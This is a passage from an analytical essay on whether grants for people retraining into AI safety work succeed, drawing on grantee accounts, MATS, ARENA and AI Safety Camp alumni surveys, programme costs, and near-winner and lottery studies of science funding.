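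Her choice makes sense if the managers already know which grants are good. If they don't, an hour reviewing old grants may improve the next hundred decisions. A fund that makes dozens of similar grants can check a sample and apply the answer to all of them. The manager who argued in 2020 that small grants weren't worth evaluating in detail was right about individual grants, since it would be absurd to spend $400 checking a $1,000 test of fit.

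Checking results would not cost much. If a reviewer needs four hours to trace one recipient and costs $100 an hour, checking 33 upskilling grants would take 132 hours and cost $13,200. That sample is about large enough to tell a 10% success rate from a 25% one. The LTFF was spending about $900,000 a year on skill-building grants in 2022 and early 2023, so the check would have cost about 1.5% of one year's spending on them. A commenter on *Review of past grants* thought it reasonable to spend 2% to 8% of the budget on evaluation, but warned that funders rarely want to pay for it. Another commenter proposed spending 2% on an outside evaluator, or $60,000 for three years of grants at $1 million a year. At the LTFF's actual size in the year to March 2023, 2% would have been about $180,000.

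Four hours may be too few if recipients don't answer emails, and someone inside the fund would have to find the records and explain them. Even doubled, the estimate would be 3% of a year's spending. A commenter suggested a cheaper check, in which the fund would email grantees a form showing what they wrote in their applications, ask how well they had done, and audit a random few. That would reach people who never reapplied, but it would depend heavily on recipients' own reports.

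Privacy is a stronger reason not to publish verdicts on individual grants than not to reach them. Sempere's table names nobody in its totals, and a fund could publish the same kind of table for upskilling alone. If there had been only one upskilling grant, the table would have revealed that recipient's result, because anyone could have looked up whose grant it was. But the 2022–23 list has 56 skill-building grants, so reporting that, say, 12 recipients were working in the field two years later would identify no one. Readers would still have to trust the person who sorted the cases, so the fund would need to publish its definition of success before anyone started counting, and ideally have an outsider re-check a few of the files.

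Public grading could also harm junior people, which is a reason for care. A first employer who reads that someone's grant was "not successful" may reject them without looking further, and applicants who expect to be graded publicly may ask for money only when they are sure of the result. But beginners also lose useful information when nobody checks results. Someone deciding whether to leave an engineering job for six months of study on 70% of the pay would want to know whether one in four people like them ends up in the field or one in ten. The reader who asked Parikh the question in 2023 said the success rate would affect how often they recommended the path to others.

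Funders also lose out when results go unchecked. Parikh explains in *Closing the LTFF* that he did not hand the fund's name to a new team because its track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. That is a good reason for a new name, but the fund never measured which of those judgements were right, so the lessons left with the people who made them. Funders that built career-transition programmes while the LTFF was running could have used such measurements to decide how much to spend on self-study.

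In the summer of 2023, Bergal listed seven grants that stood out to her as great, including a podcast, Miles's videos, a forecasting tournament and the training programme SERI MATS. None seems to have been a stipend for a beginner to study, but that may only be because people who were beginners in 2022 had not yet had time to do anything remarkable.

Nearly all of the 56 grants ended more than two years ago, so there has been time for results to appear, and EA Funds presumably still has the applications, scores and progress reports. EA Funds promises the first quarterly report on the Transformative AI Fund, including an impact assessment, before the end of 2026, but no recipient of the new fund's money can have a two-year result before 2028. The old fund's files are therefore the quickest way to learn how upskilling grants turn out.

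## What recipients and trainees report about themselves

Outsiders can't see those files, but they can read some people's accounts of their own months of study and the alumni figures that training programmes publish. The accounts come from people who chose to write them, and the programmes that publish the figures also have to raise money.

### Three accounts of studying alone

Jay Bailey had been a software engineer for three or four years, with little or no machine learning experience, when the LTFF paid him to study AI alignment. In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* he describes working through the underlying mathematics, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does well) and transformers (the design behind today's language models). Five months after the grant he had a place at MATS, where he would spend two months in Berkeley doing research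 under Owain Evans. If the grant was meant to speed up his entry into the field, it went about as well as the fund could have hoped.

Jay Bailey later revised his view of which work suited him, so a funder who asked about his fit at the end of the five months would have got a different answer. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* explains why he was moving from interpretability to evaluations, which means testing what AI models can do and how they behave. He thought he could eventually do okay at interpretability, but that other people would get better at it faster and be a better use of an organisation's money. He felt he could contribute to evaluations immediately. He went on to work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and then at Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, according to MATS's *Jay Bailey* page.

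Bailey also had a loose plan to leave the field if he couldn't get a job in it and funders rejected him twice. Few of the LTFF's published descriptions contain anything as definite. He said he published his setbacks so that people whose own plans were going wrong could compare themselves with him. He warned that newcomers mostly see the impressive research and mistake it for the average.

Even he did not work entirely alone during his five months. When a reader asked how he had formed a view about which research agendas were promising, he credited an introductory course with a discussion group. He thought the discussions had been a key part of it, but couldn't be sure because he didn't know what would have happened if he hadn't taken part.

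*My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (BorisTheBrave, 2025) describes a sabbatical spent on upskilling and independent projects, and doesn't mention a grant. Some of the projects led to useful work, including one on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding what a model represents internally. Others failed quickly, and the author dropped them and wrote up the ones that still had something to teach, mostly negative results. A funder could reasonably ask every solo recipient for a list like this, because it shows what they did even when nothing worked, and it would be hard to write for someone who had done very little in the six months. The account is also a reminder that a person with savings may do the same study without a grant.

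*I'm leaving AI alignment* describes its author's four years of trying to become an alignment researcher before giving up. Thanks to Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher in the area, they had funding for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, after which they had to apply for more. The author calls funding the main requirement for independent research because it enables everything else, but doesn't blame the funders. They write that people treated them well, that nobody except themselves should have acted differently, and that readers should stay in the field.

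It is hard to tell what this case is evidence against. The author might have succeeded with steadier funding, or funders may have been right not to pay for more. A funder could call the nine months a successful test of the author's fit, since the author left the field soon after the funding ended. But the test came late, because most of the four years came before the funding.

Bailey is the only one of these three people known to have received an upskilling grant from the LTFF, and he wrote about it days after getting good news. Someone whose grant led to nothing has little reason to write a post. Readers can therefore learn from public accounts what can go wrong, but almost nothing about how often it does.

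### What three programmes publish

Training programmes have more people to count. Besides MATS, two programmes resemble what upskilling grants pay for. ARENA is a five-week course in London on machine-learning engineering for AI safety. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into online teams that work part-time for about three months on a project that a research lead proposes.

Their figures are better than most in the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) checked what 17 such programmes had published about their results. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had a comparison group. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes.

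| Source of the figures | People covered | Response rate | Share working in AI safety | What they would have done otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 | 46% | 78%, of whom more than a third were independent | 30% would have taken part without a stipend |
| MATS survey, third quarter of 2025 | 123 | Not published | 83–100% by cohort in the table, "50–80%+" in the summary | Not reported |
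| ARENA survey, June 2026 | 26 | Everyone who finished | 23% had a job agreed, in every case before the course | Would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material alone |
| AI Safety Camp's own list, 2025 | 43 jobs | Not a survey | Not reported | Individual testimonials |

Supporters of upskilling would most like to cite the 78% figure from the MATS survey. It combines the 49% of respondents who were employed or interning in alignment with the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Counting independent researchers as successes is a little circular if the question is whether to fund independent work, because a funder could raise this part of the success rate just by paying more people to continue.

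More than half of the alumni also didn't answer the survey. If the 72 who did were 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 are known to have been working in alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the other 85 were and 90% if all of them were, though neither extreme is likely. If the people who didn't answer were half as likely as those who did to be working in alignment, the share would be about 57%, which is still impressive.

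One respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. The MATS report lists the current work of three such alumni, two of whom answered too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three mentioned working at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and one of those two also mentioned alignment. A funder needs to decide whether to classify such jobs as safety or capabilities work before counting them.

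The 2025 MATS survey is newer but harder to use. In the most recent cohort, which had 18 respondents, 94% are listed as working at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Both figures can be right only if almost every respondent is counted in both categories. MATS warns that respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Applicants are more likely to see figures like the one in MATS's recruitment post for summer 2026, which puts the share of alumni now working directly in AI safety or security at about 80%.

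ARENA got answers from all 26 people who finished its course in June 2026 by asking them on the last day. That almost removes the problem of non-response, but the last day is much too early to learn about careers. Six participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, another six were in hiring processes, eight were applying, five planned to apply, and one was heading for an adjacent field. ARENA calls these outcomes "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool", but all six people with jobs had received their offers before the course began, and only two of the hiring processes had come about because of the course.

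The skill figures are participants' self-ratings. Their average confidence that they could build an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, rose from 2.9 to 7.6 out of ten. People who have just spent a week on something usually know more about it, so their skill probably did improve, but by an uncertain amount. ARENA gives applicants a coding test before admitting them, and a practical test at the end would have given a funder better evidence than the ratings did.

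ARENA also describes its course as a way for participants to test their fit. Their confidence that AI safety was right for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of ten, and nobody in the June cohort had decided to leave the area altogether. In an earlier cohort of 33, according to ARENA, four people moved straight into AI safety roles and two (6%) turned against working in the field. That may be the right share for a course that selects people likely to pursue AI safety, but it means few of them needed the test.

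AI Safety Camp counts 43 jobs and ten new organisations among its alumni, and stresses that these are only the ones it knows of. It doesn't give the number of participants alongside these counts. It reports 251 participants in its first eight editions, and the ninth had about 130, so 43 jobs would be roughly one for every nine people. The list leaves out many alumni who do PhDs or independent research. It also includes a job at OpenAI, although the organisers consider positions there net negative.

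The camp paid outsiders to evaluate it and publish the result, which the richer programmes had not done. The evaluators, Arb Research, warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some who seemed to enter the field because of it might have done so anyway. One member of Arb had taken part in early editions, and the camp's organisers advised reading the report with some scepticism.

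### Who gets in, and what they get there

A donor can't tell from any of these rates how often solo upskilling works, because the programmes choose different people and give them things that a stipend doesn't buy.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026, and it made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. ARENA had 571 applications and made either 30 or 35 offers, as its report gives both figures. The LTFF funded about 30% of its applicants in the year to March 2023. The applicant pools differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but MATS fellows faced far more competition than typical LTFF grantees and would probably have done better than them without any help.

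The finding was that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part unpaid. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have got into alignment anyway, and that MATS may be "measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect". This goes a bit far, since someone willing to take part without a stipend might still have got nowhere without MATS. But the finding does show that the stipend, the one element a MATS fellowship shares with a solo grant, made no difference to whether nearly a third of alumni took part.

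Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and that it doesn't need every hire to be one that would never have happened without MATS. That is reasonable, but it means the programme's effect should be measured by the time it saves. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Another 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines "probably" with the weaker "possibly".

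In a 2025 survey on how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A person studying at home can gain the skills and may get a line on their CV, although "independent study" means less to an employer than a place at MATS, which 2,000 people wanted. They are unlikely to get a reference from someone who has watched them work. If skills are only about a quarter of the benefits alumni report, we should expect a solo grant to do much less for someone's career than MATS does, even if the person learns just as much.

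Participants in the structured programmes often describe how they would have managed alone. One ARENA participant thought they could have learned almost as fast alone, and that the course's main benefit was the structure and motivation "for it to actually happen". Another doubted that they would have learned even 10% of the material by themselves. A project lead at AI Safety Camp wrote that weekly meetings had several times got him to finish work he would otherwise have put off until the next day. These are guesses by people who chose a programme over studying alone, but they fit BlueDot's advice against studying alone.

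Non-response would also be worse for solo grants. MATS has cohorts, alumni who meet at conferences, and staff who know them, and it still heard from fewer than half of its alumni. A person who spent four months at home on a stipend in 2022 has only the fund to keep in touch with, and the fund took one progress report from them. A survey of such people would probably reach mainly those who are still in the field.

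Programmes also count some of the same successes. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which draws on profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, found nine people who had done both MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven who had done both MATS and ARENA. (Clay put the share of all alumni now working in AI safety at 80%, but admitted that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit".) MATS and AI Safety Camp can both claim some credit for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. Its co-founder Marius Hobbhahn has said that it would not exist without MATS, and AI Safety Camp lists both founders among its alumni. Both programmes may have been necessary, but adding up their claims would count Apollo twice. Bailey, too, could appear in both the LTFF's and MATS's lists of successes, so neither should claim all the credit.

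### What a place costs

The published costs cover different things, so they are only roughly comparable to the $50,000 that the LTFF paid for six months of upskilling.

A MATS fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager's time. The stipend and computing budget come to $2,250 a week, compared with about $1,920 a week for the $50,000 solo grant. MATS clearly costs more per week once housing and staff are included, but it lasts about half as long, and $50,000 would cover the stipends and computing budgets of almost two fellows.

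ARENA pays for travel and accommodation but gives no stipend, so it is much cheaper for the funder, and participants go five weeks without earnings. ARENA has called itself one of the most cost-effective programmes of its kind, but its reports on results don't include a cost per participant.

AI Safety Camp is cheaper still. Its organisers once budgeted $313,000 for an edition with 40 research leads and 120 team members, or about $1,960 per person, including stipends of $1,500 for leads and $1,000 for team members. A version without stipends would have cost $58,000, or around $450 per person if 130 people had joined. One alumnus guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS, which looks right for the version without stipends but too high for the version with them. The 12th edition, for which AI Safety Camp was raising money in early 2026, needed $126,000 for its basic costs.

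The organisers of AI Safety Camp reported a preliminary result from Arb that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. At $1,960 a place, between one in six and one in 15 participants would have become researchers, which is consistent with the rough count of one job for every nine people.

If that estimate is right, a $50,000 solo grant would cost more per researcher than the camp even if every recipient succeeded. A $12,600 grant, the median for study-only grants in the LTFF's 2022–23 list, would match the camp's upper figure of $30,000 only if 42% of recipients became researchers who otherwise wouldn't have.

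There are several reasons to doubt so large a gap. Camp participants work part-time alongside a degree or a job, so someone else pays most of their living costs. Arb warns about people who were already interested, so the number who became researchers because of the camp is probably lower. The camp's projects also received $1.4 million in later grants, including $125,000 from the LTFF for one team, and the full cost per researcher would include some of that money. Discounting the camp's results by three-quarters would raise its cost per researcher to between $48,000 and $120,000, still well below the $500,000 for a $50,000 solo grant with a 10% chance of success. The solo figure also needs a discount for people who would have become researchers without the grant.

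### Programme, employer or stipend

On cost grounds, the money for a beginner's six months is better spent on a structured programme, which gives weekly feedback and whose admissions process is a check that the grantmaker doesn't have to carry out. Bailey, who went from a solo grant to MATS, wrote that AI Safety Camp was the best way he knew to turn money into AI safety talent, although he said this was "largely based on vibes".

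Programmes can't always use more money, though. Kidd describes mentors as MATS's main client. They volunteer their time, choose their own fellows, and won't work with people they consider weak. Strong mentors are also much rarer than strong applicants, so extra money can fund more places at MATS only if good mentors are willing to supervise the fellows. AI Safety Camp gets around the shortage by accepting less experienced project leads, and some critics think this lowers its quality. An LTFF manager who assessed it was unexcited about almost all the research leads in one edition, considered funding just the few promising teams, and recommended against a grant.

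That decision points to one advantage of grants to individuals, where the funder chooses who gets the money. A donor to a programme has to accept its choice of people and projects. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Linda Linsefors, one of the organisers, defended accepting any project with a reasonable plan and a theory of how it would help, on the grounds that participants are adults. She also reported that one participant in the previous edition regretted joining because they could have learned more doing something else. A small solo grant might have been better for that person.

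An employer could use the same $50,000 to hire a beginner for six months. The recipient would have a supervisor and colleagues, and at the end the employer would decide whether to keep them, which is an unambiguous result. Junior staff need supervision, so the obstacle is again other people's time. Money is also an obstacle. AI Safety Camp's organisers wrote in 2025 that the field's bottlenecks had shifted to funding for salaries and the management of organisations. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. A person who has studied alone for six months will be applying for the same junior jobs as these graduates, most of whom will have a mentor to vouch for them. If a funder can pay for one more job or one more trainee, this is a strong reason to choose the job.

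Solo grants make most sense for people the programmes can't take, such as those who can't move to Berkeley or London for three months because they have children or jobs. But some part-time courses are also designed for people in this position. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), which runs a 14-week course for people who can't leave their careers, studies or families. A funder should probably ask a solo applicant whether a course like this would suit them before paying for full-time study.

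Others aren't ready for a programme. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme and wants people who can already program well in Python. MATS filters out applicants whose background is too weak before mentors see their applications. Bailey would probably have struggled to get into MATS as a software engineer with almost no machine learning, and five months of study got him in. A solo grant used this way is preparation for a programme, and it has clearly failed if the programme turns the person down.

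The ARENA survey gives some idea of how long such a grant needs to be. Participants thought that learning the four taught weeks of the course alone (the fifth was for projects) would have taken them an average of 9.6 weeks, so by their estimate the teaching made them about 2.4 times as fast. The gap may be shrinking. Estimates for the interpretability week fell from 3.5 weeks of self-study in autumn 2025 to 2.4 in June 2026, perhaps because AI systems are good tutors, or because the June cohort had more PhD students. A weaker applicant would need longer than these people, and someone without a timetable may not finish at all. But ten weeks at the rate of the LTFF's $50,000 grant would cost about $19,000. A funder could pay for ten weeks, set a practical test, and decide whether to fund the other four months after seeing the result.

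## What comparisons with narrowly rejected applicants can show

A practical test after ten weeks would show what a recipient can do, but not whether they would have learned it without the money. Alumni surveys don't settle that either. When MATS asked its alumni whether their publications would have happened anyway, they could only guess, and MATS could only ask people it had admitted. A funder that keeps its records can look up what happened to the applicants it narrowly rejected and compare them with recipients. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison in AI safety, but economists and sociologists have made several for ordinary science grants.

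### From scores to an estimate

A near-winner comparison, also known as regression discontinuity, sets applicants just above a funding cut-off against those just below it. It works because a small difference in score is mostly luck. If two applicants score 2.6 and 2.4 on the LTFF's scale, the gap between them is probably smaller than the gap between two managers' scores for either one. With a bar of 2.5, only the first applicant gets the money. Over many such pairs the luck evens out, so a large difference in what the two groups do afterwards is probably due to the funding decision.

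In practice, the funder would:

1. Express each score as a distance from the bar in force at the time, so that it can combine applications from different periods.
2. Take the people within a narrow band on either side, and check that the two groups had similar experience when they applied.
3. Trace everyone in both groups after the same interval, using one definition of success.
4. Compare the success rates, correcting for the scores if the band is wide.

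The correction matters because applicants with higher scores tend to do better anyway. Suppose that 30% of rejected applicants who scored 1.5 are working in AI safety two years later, and 35% of those who scored 2.0. Extending that trend gives 40% at the bar of 2.5. Among funded applicants, the shares are 65% at a score of 3.0 and 70% at 3.5, and extending that trend back gives 60% at the bar. The grant therefore added 20 percentage points for a borderline applicant. With equal numbers of applicants at each score, a fund that compared all funded applicants with all rejected ones would find 67.5% against 32.5%, and would credit its grants with 35 points.

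The estimate applies only to borderline applicants. This makes it useful to a fund deciding whether to raise or lower its bar, but it provides little information about the strongest applicants, who might gain more from a grant or might succeed without one.

### Grants for newly qualified scientists

Postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pay recent PhD graduates to train as researchers, are the closest thing to upskilling grants in this research. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, used every application from 1980 to 2000, successful or not. A fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%, which implies that applicants without a fellowship published about five. An ordinary regression gave the same result as the comparison with narrowly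 rejected applicants.

Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, looked at careers instead. The fellowships raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. They raised the chance of an R01, the standard grant for scientists who run their own projects, by 4.6 to 6.1 points, so the NIH paid for 16 to 22 fellowships for each additional person who got an R01. In its summary of the work, the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, 2018) raised the question of whether fellowships create research careers or only delay people's exit. The same could be true of an upskilling grant, which may keep someone in AI safety only as long as the money lasts, yet a survey on the last day of the grant would count that person as a success.

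*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studies a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs grants of €250,000. Every winner has a higher score than every loser. The paper compares the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Outcome | Narrow winners | Near-winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
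| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also collected more than twice as much in later grants as the near-winners, a difference of about €180,000. Neighbouring ranks elsewhere on the list didn't differ significantly, so the gap at the cut-off is unlikely to reflect ability. This pattern of early success bringing more success is called the "Matthew effect". Yet the winners' publications and citations did not jump at the cut-off.

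Part of the gap arose because near-winners gave up applying. But winners who applied also succeeded more often, about 44% of the time (26 ÷ 59) compared with 25% for near-winners (10 ÷ 40). The earlier grant may have impressed reviewers, or the money may have given winners time to write a better proposal.

The Dutch programme would seem very successful to a funder that measured later grants, but ineffective to one that counted papers. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a comparison of funded and unfunded British applicants, similarly found that awards greatly increased research income but made no significant difference to publications or citations. It used statistical weighting to make the two groups comparable, which is weaker than comparing applicants just above and below a cut-off because weighting can only adjust for recorded differences.

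These results conflict with Jacob and Lefgren's finding that NIH fellowships led to an extra paper. The NIH fellows may have had more to gain from protected time than the Dutch applicants, who could perhaps publish just as much in another post. Either way, "received further funding" is a bad measure of success for upskilling grants, because a first stipend may help someone get a second even if they learned nothing from it.

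### Near-winners who overtake winners

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares junior scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an R01 grant from the NIH between 1990 and 2005. All had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. The 561 narrow winners received an average of $1.3 million over five years. Before the decision, they did not differ significantly from the 623 who just missed on any of 11 measures, including past papers, citations and the standing of their institutions.

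Narrowly missing a grant added about 12.6 percentage points to an applicant's chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good within ten years. The near-winners who stayed published about as many papers as the winners, but in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

NIH officials don't follow the scores exactly, so they could fund a promising applicant who scored below the line, which would bias the comparison. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted who got the money from whether a score fell above or below the line, and used that prediction in place of the actual decision. The near-winners also did better in this analysis, called a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity.

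They thought failure might teach people something or strengthen their resolve. Another explanation is that rejection drove out the weaker scientists and left a stronger group. To test this, they removed narrow winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-winners were still ahead, though by a smaller margin.

Later work has made the alternative look more likely. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Vincent Traag of Leiden University and his colleagues repeated the Dutch and American analyses with 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Narrowly rejected applicants who reapplied did have more highly cited work than narrow winners who reapplied, but the difference disappeared when the team also counted people who never reapplied. Rejected scientists probably try again mainly when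 their research is going well, while winners try again regardless. One of the preprint's reviewers thought a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund, accounted for the whole effect.

The same mistake would be easy to make with upskilling grants. Suppose there are 100 funded and 100 narrowly rejected applicants, with 50 strong and 50 weaker people in each group. Two years later, 40 strong and 30 weaker people from the funded group are still in the field, compared with 35 strong and 10 weaker people from the rejected group. The grants kept 25 more people in the field, five of them strong. But 78% of the rejected people who stayed are strong, compared with 57% of the funded ones, so a fund has to count everyone who applied, because looking only at people still in the field would lead it to conclude that rejection was good for them.

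Traag's team also measured how misleading a simple comparison can be. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding later won a larger grant, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Near the cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap that could be due to chance, and the team estimated the causal effect at about three percentage points. A donor relying on the raw 11-point gap would have overestimated the effect almost fourfold.

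### How far this carries over

These grants are very different from a six-month stipend for study. The average R01 in the American study was worth about 100 times the LTFF's median study-only grant of $12,600, and the Dutch grant was worth about 20 times that median. The scientists already had doctorates, and most had supervisors or colleagues, whereas many upskilling recipients are trying out a field from home. Publications are a suitable measure of success for a postdoctoral fellow but a poor one for someone who is learning to train models.

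Small grants normally have small effects, which is a reason to doubt that six months of study adds 20 percentage points to anyone's chance of staying in the field. But a small grant could also do more than a large one, because a scientist who misses an NIH R01 grant usually still has a job in science, while a software engineer who misses a stipend may stay in their old job. Studies of NIH grants can't settle this question.

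Young people also improve without help. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared winners and losers of Russian grants in medicine and found no effect on productivity. It attributed the small benefit that appeared after adding studies from other countries to productive young scientists maturing. People apply for upskilling grants when they are keen to learn, so many rejected applicants will have learned a good deal by themselves.

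A harder problem is that rejection itself may affect applicants. The comparison measures the difference between getting a grant and being turned down for one, not the difference between getting a grant and having no fund to apply to. If a refusal convinces a beginner that they aren't good enough, the gap between the groups will include the harm of the refusal as well as the benefit of the money, and the fund will look more useful than it was. The fund could learn something about this effect by telling some near-winners how close they came, which Bol and colleagues recommend anyway as a free way to stop good people from giving up.

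### What the LTFF's files would allow

The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications carefully only near its funding bar, but comparing applicants just above the bar with those just below it requires precise scores only in that range. The 878 applications from the year to March 2023 are also old enough for the results to be visible.

Suppose the fund wants to detect a difference between 60% of funded applicants and 40% of near-winners still working in the field. It keeps the 5% level and 80% power of the earlier portfolio test but makes the test two-sided, so that it would also notice if grants did harm. The number of people needed in each group is

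(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.60 − 0.40)² ≈ 94.1,

or 95 people. Other differences need more.

| Still in the field, funded against near-winners | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% against 40% | 95 |
| 25% against 10% | 97 |
| 60% against 46% | 196 |
| 60% against 50% | 385 |

For 25% against 10%, that is 194 people in total, compared with 33 for the earlier test.

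The year to March 2023 would have just enough applicants for 95 people on each side if the fund included every kind of grant. The funded group would be 36% of the 263 grants, and the rejected group would be about 15% of the other applications, so many people in the comparison would not be especially close to the bar. The fund would need even more people to correct for their scores.

There aren't enough applicants near the bar to study upskilling grants alone. The two published lists from January 2022 to March 2024 contain 76 skill-building grants, many of which probably scored well above the bar. If a third of the recipients were near it, the fund would have about 25 people on each side and could reliably detect only a gap of about 37 percentage points or more, such as 68% against 31%. To enlarge the sample, the fund could add unlisted grants, later years and early-career research stipends,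 or several funders could pool their records, as the six in Traag's study did.

### When the bar moved

Increases in the bar also allow a comparison between people with the same score who applied at different times. Someone who scored 2.3 in mid-2022 got a grant, but someone who scored 2.3 in early 2023 did not. The new bar would have excluded 28% of earlier 2022 grants, or roughly 50 of the 186 published from that year. Perhaps ten of those 50 were for skill-building.

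Comparing applicants with the same score avoids the need to correct for differences in score. But circumstances differed before and after November 2022. FTX had collapsed, so rejected applicants had fewer other funders to turn to. The fund also thought that applications had improved in 2023. If so, a 2.3 that year may have come from a better applicant than a 2.3 in 2022.

A fund can partly correct for changes between years by using applicants whose treatment didn't change. Suppose that 60% of the 2022 applicants who scored between 2.0 and 2.5 stayed in the field, compared with 45% of those the fund rejected in 2023. Among applicants who scored above 2.5, which earned a grant in both years, the share who stayed fell from 70% to 65%. Five points of the 15-point gap are then probably due to changes between the years, and the other ten to the grant. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.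 It is more reliable than the simple gap but less precise, because chance variation in four groups affects the estimate instead of two, and 50 people in the main group would be too few to detect a ten-point effect.

The mid-2023 decision to put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of grants above the bar is harder to use for this kind of comparison. The managers expected to make several of those grants later. If they chose the most promising ones, comparing the people they eventually funded with the people they didn't would bring back the bias the method is meant to remove. It is safer to compare everyone on hold, funded or not, with similarly scored applicants who got an answer a few months earlier. This would show only the effect of a delay and a lower chance of funding, not the full effect of a grant, but that is still worth knowing because a beginner who has handed in their notice may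 not be able to wait four months.

### What could spoil the comparison

A manager who likes an application at 2.4 can raise their own score slightly to get it over the funding line. If managers do this for the best borderline applicants, or for people they know, the winners will be stronger than the near-winners even before the grants are made. Wang and colleagues found no significant pile-up of scores on one side of the line, but outside reviewers had set those scores, whereas LTFF managers knew where the line was and scored with it in mind.

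The fund can run the same check. If 80 applications fell within 0.2 of the bar, about 40 should be on each side, and a split as uneven as 52 to 28 would happen by chance about one time in 100. If the fund finds nudging, it can use the scores managers gave before discussing an application, provided it kept them.

Rejected applicants could also apply to Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants or Manifund. If 30% of them got an equally useful grant from one of these, a true effect of 20 points would appear as a 14-point difference between the groups, and the study would need 196 people in each group instead of 95. The funder can recover the 20 points by dividing 14 by 0.7, the gap between the 100% of accepted applicants and the 30% of rejected applicants who got a grant. The 20 points are the effect of a grant on the person who gets it. The 14 points are what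 this fund added given that other funders existed, which is the figure a donor needs when choosing between funds.

Rejected applicants have little reason to answer a fund's emails, and those who left the field are the hardest to find. Suppose 60% of grantees are still in AI safety, compared with 38 of 95 narrowly rejected applicants (40%). If the fund finds all 38 but only 25 of the 57 who left, it will calculate a rate of 60% for the rejected group too, and the 20-point difference will disappear. The fund therefore has to search equally hard for both groups, preferably through public profiles.

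Many of the rejected applicants never told anyone that they had applied. Wang and colleagues worked with confidential NIH records and published only de-identified data. Removing names might not be enough to protect the identities of 50 people with unusual careers, so an outsider under a confidentiality agreement should trace them, and the fund should publish only totals.

The Dutch results depended on whether one counted grants, papers or professorships, so the fund should choose its outcome before looking at the data. "Working full-time on AI safety 30 months after the decision" would be a reasonable choice. Counting from the decision treats funded and rejected applicants alike, and 30 months leaves two years after a six-month grant ends. The fund should count people living on another stipend separately.

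### Drawing lots

A funder can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, drawing lots among applicants who pass a first review. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used the draw as a randomised trial and followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. In an announcement by HERC, Oxford University's health economics centre, Philip Clarke, a member of the team, called the results inconclusive on whether funding affects later research output. This is unsurprising, since 88 people is fewer than half of the 190 that the 60-against-40 comparison needs.

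Other funders use lotteries for only some of their money. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation has used one in a single programme since 2017, according to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*. It rejects weak proposals, has a panel award half the money to the strongest, and draws the remaining winners at random. An Austrian programme for high-risk research has chosen projects partly at random since 2019 and, according to Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*, tells applicants in advance that failure is acceptable. The effects of such schemes remain "largely unknown", according to *Assessment lotteries*, a guide from CoARA, a coalition for reforming research assessment.

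*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* surveyed people who had applied for the New Zealand grants, and only 25% thought random selection was an inappropriate way to award them. More objected to it for other kinds of grant, and successful applicants viewed it more favorably than unsuccessful ones.

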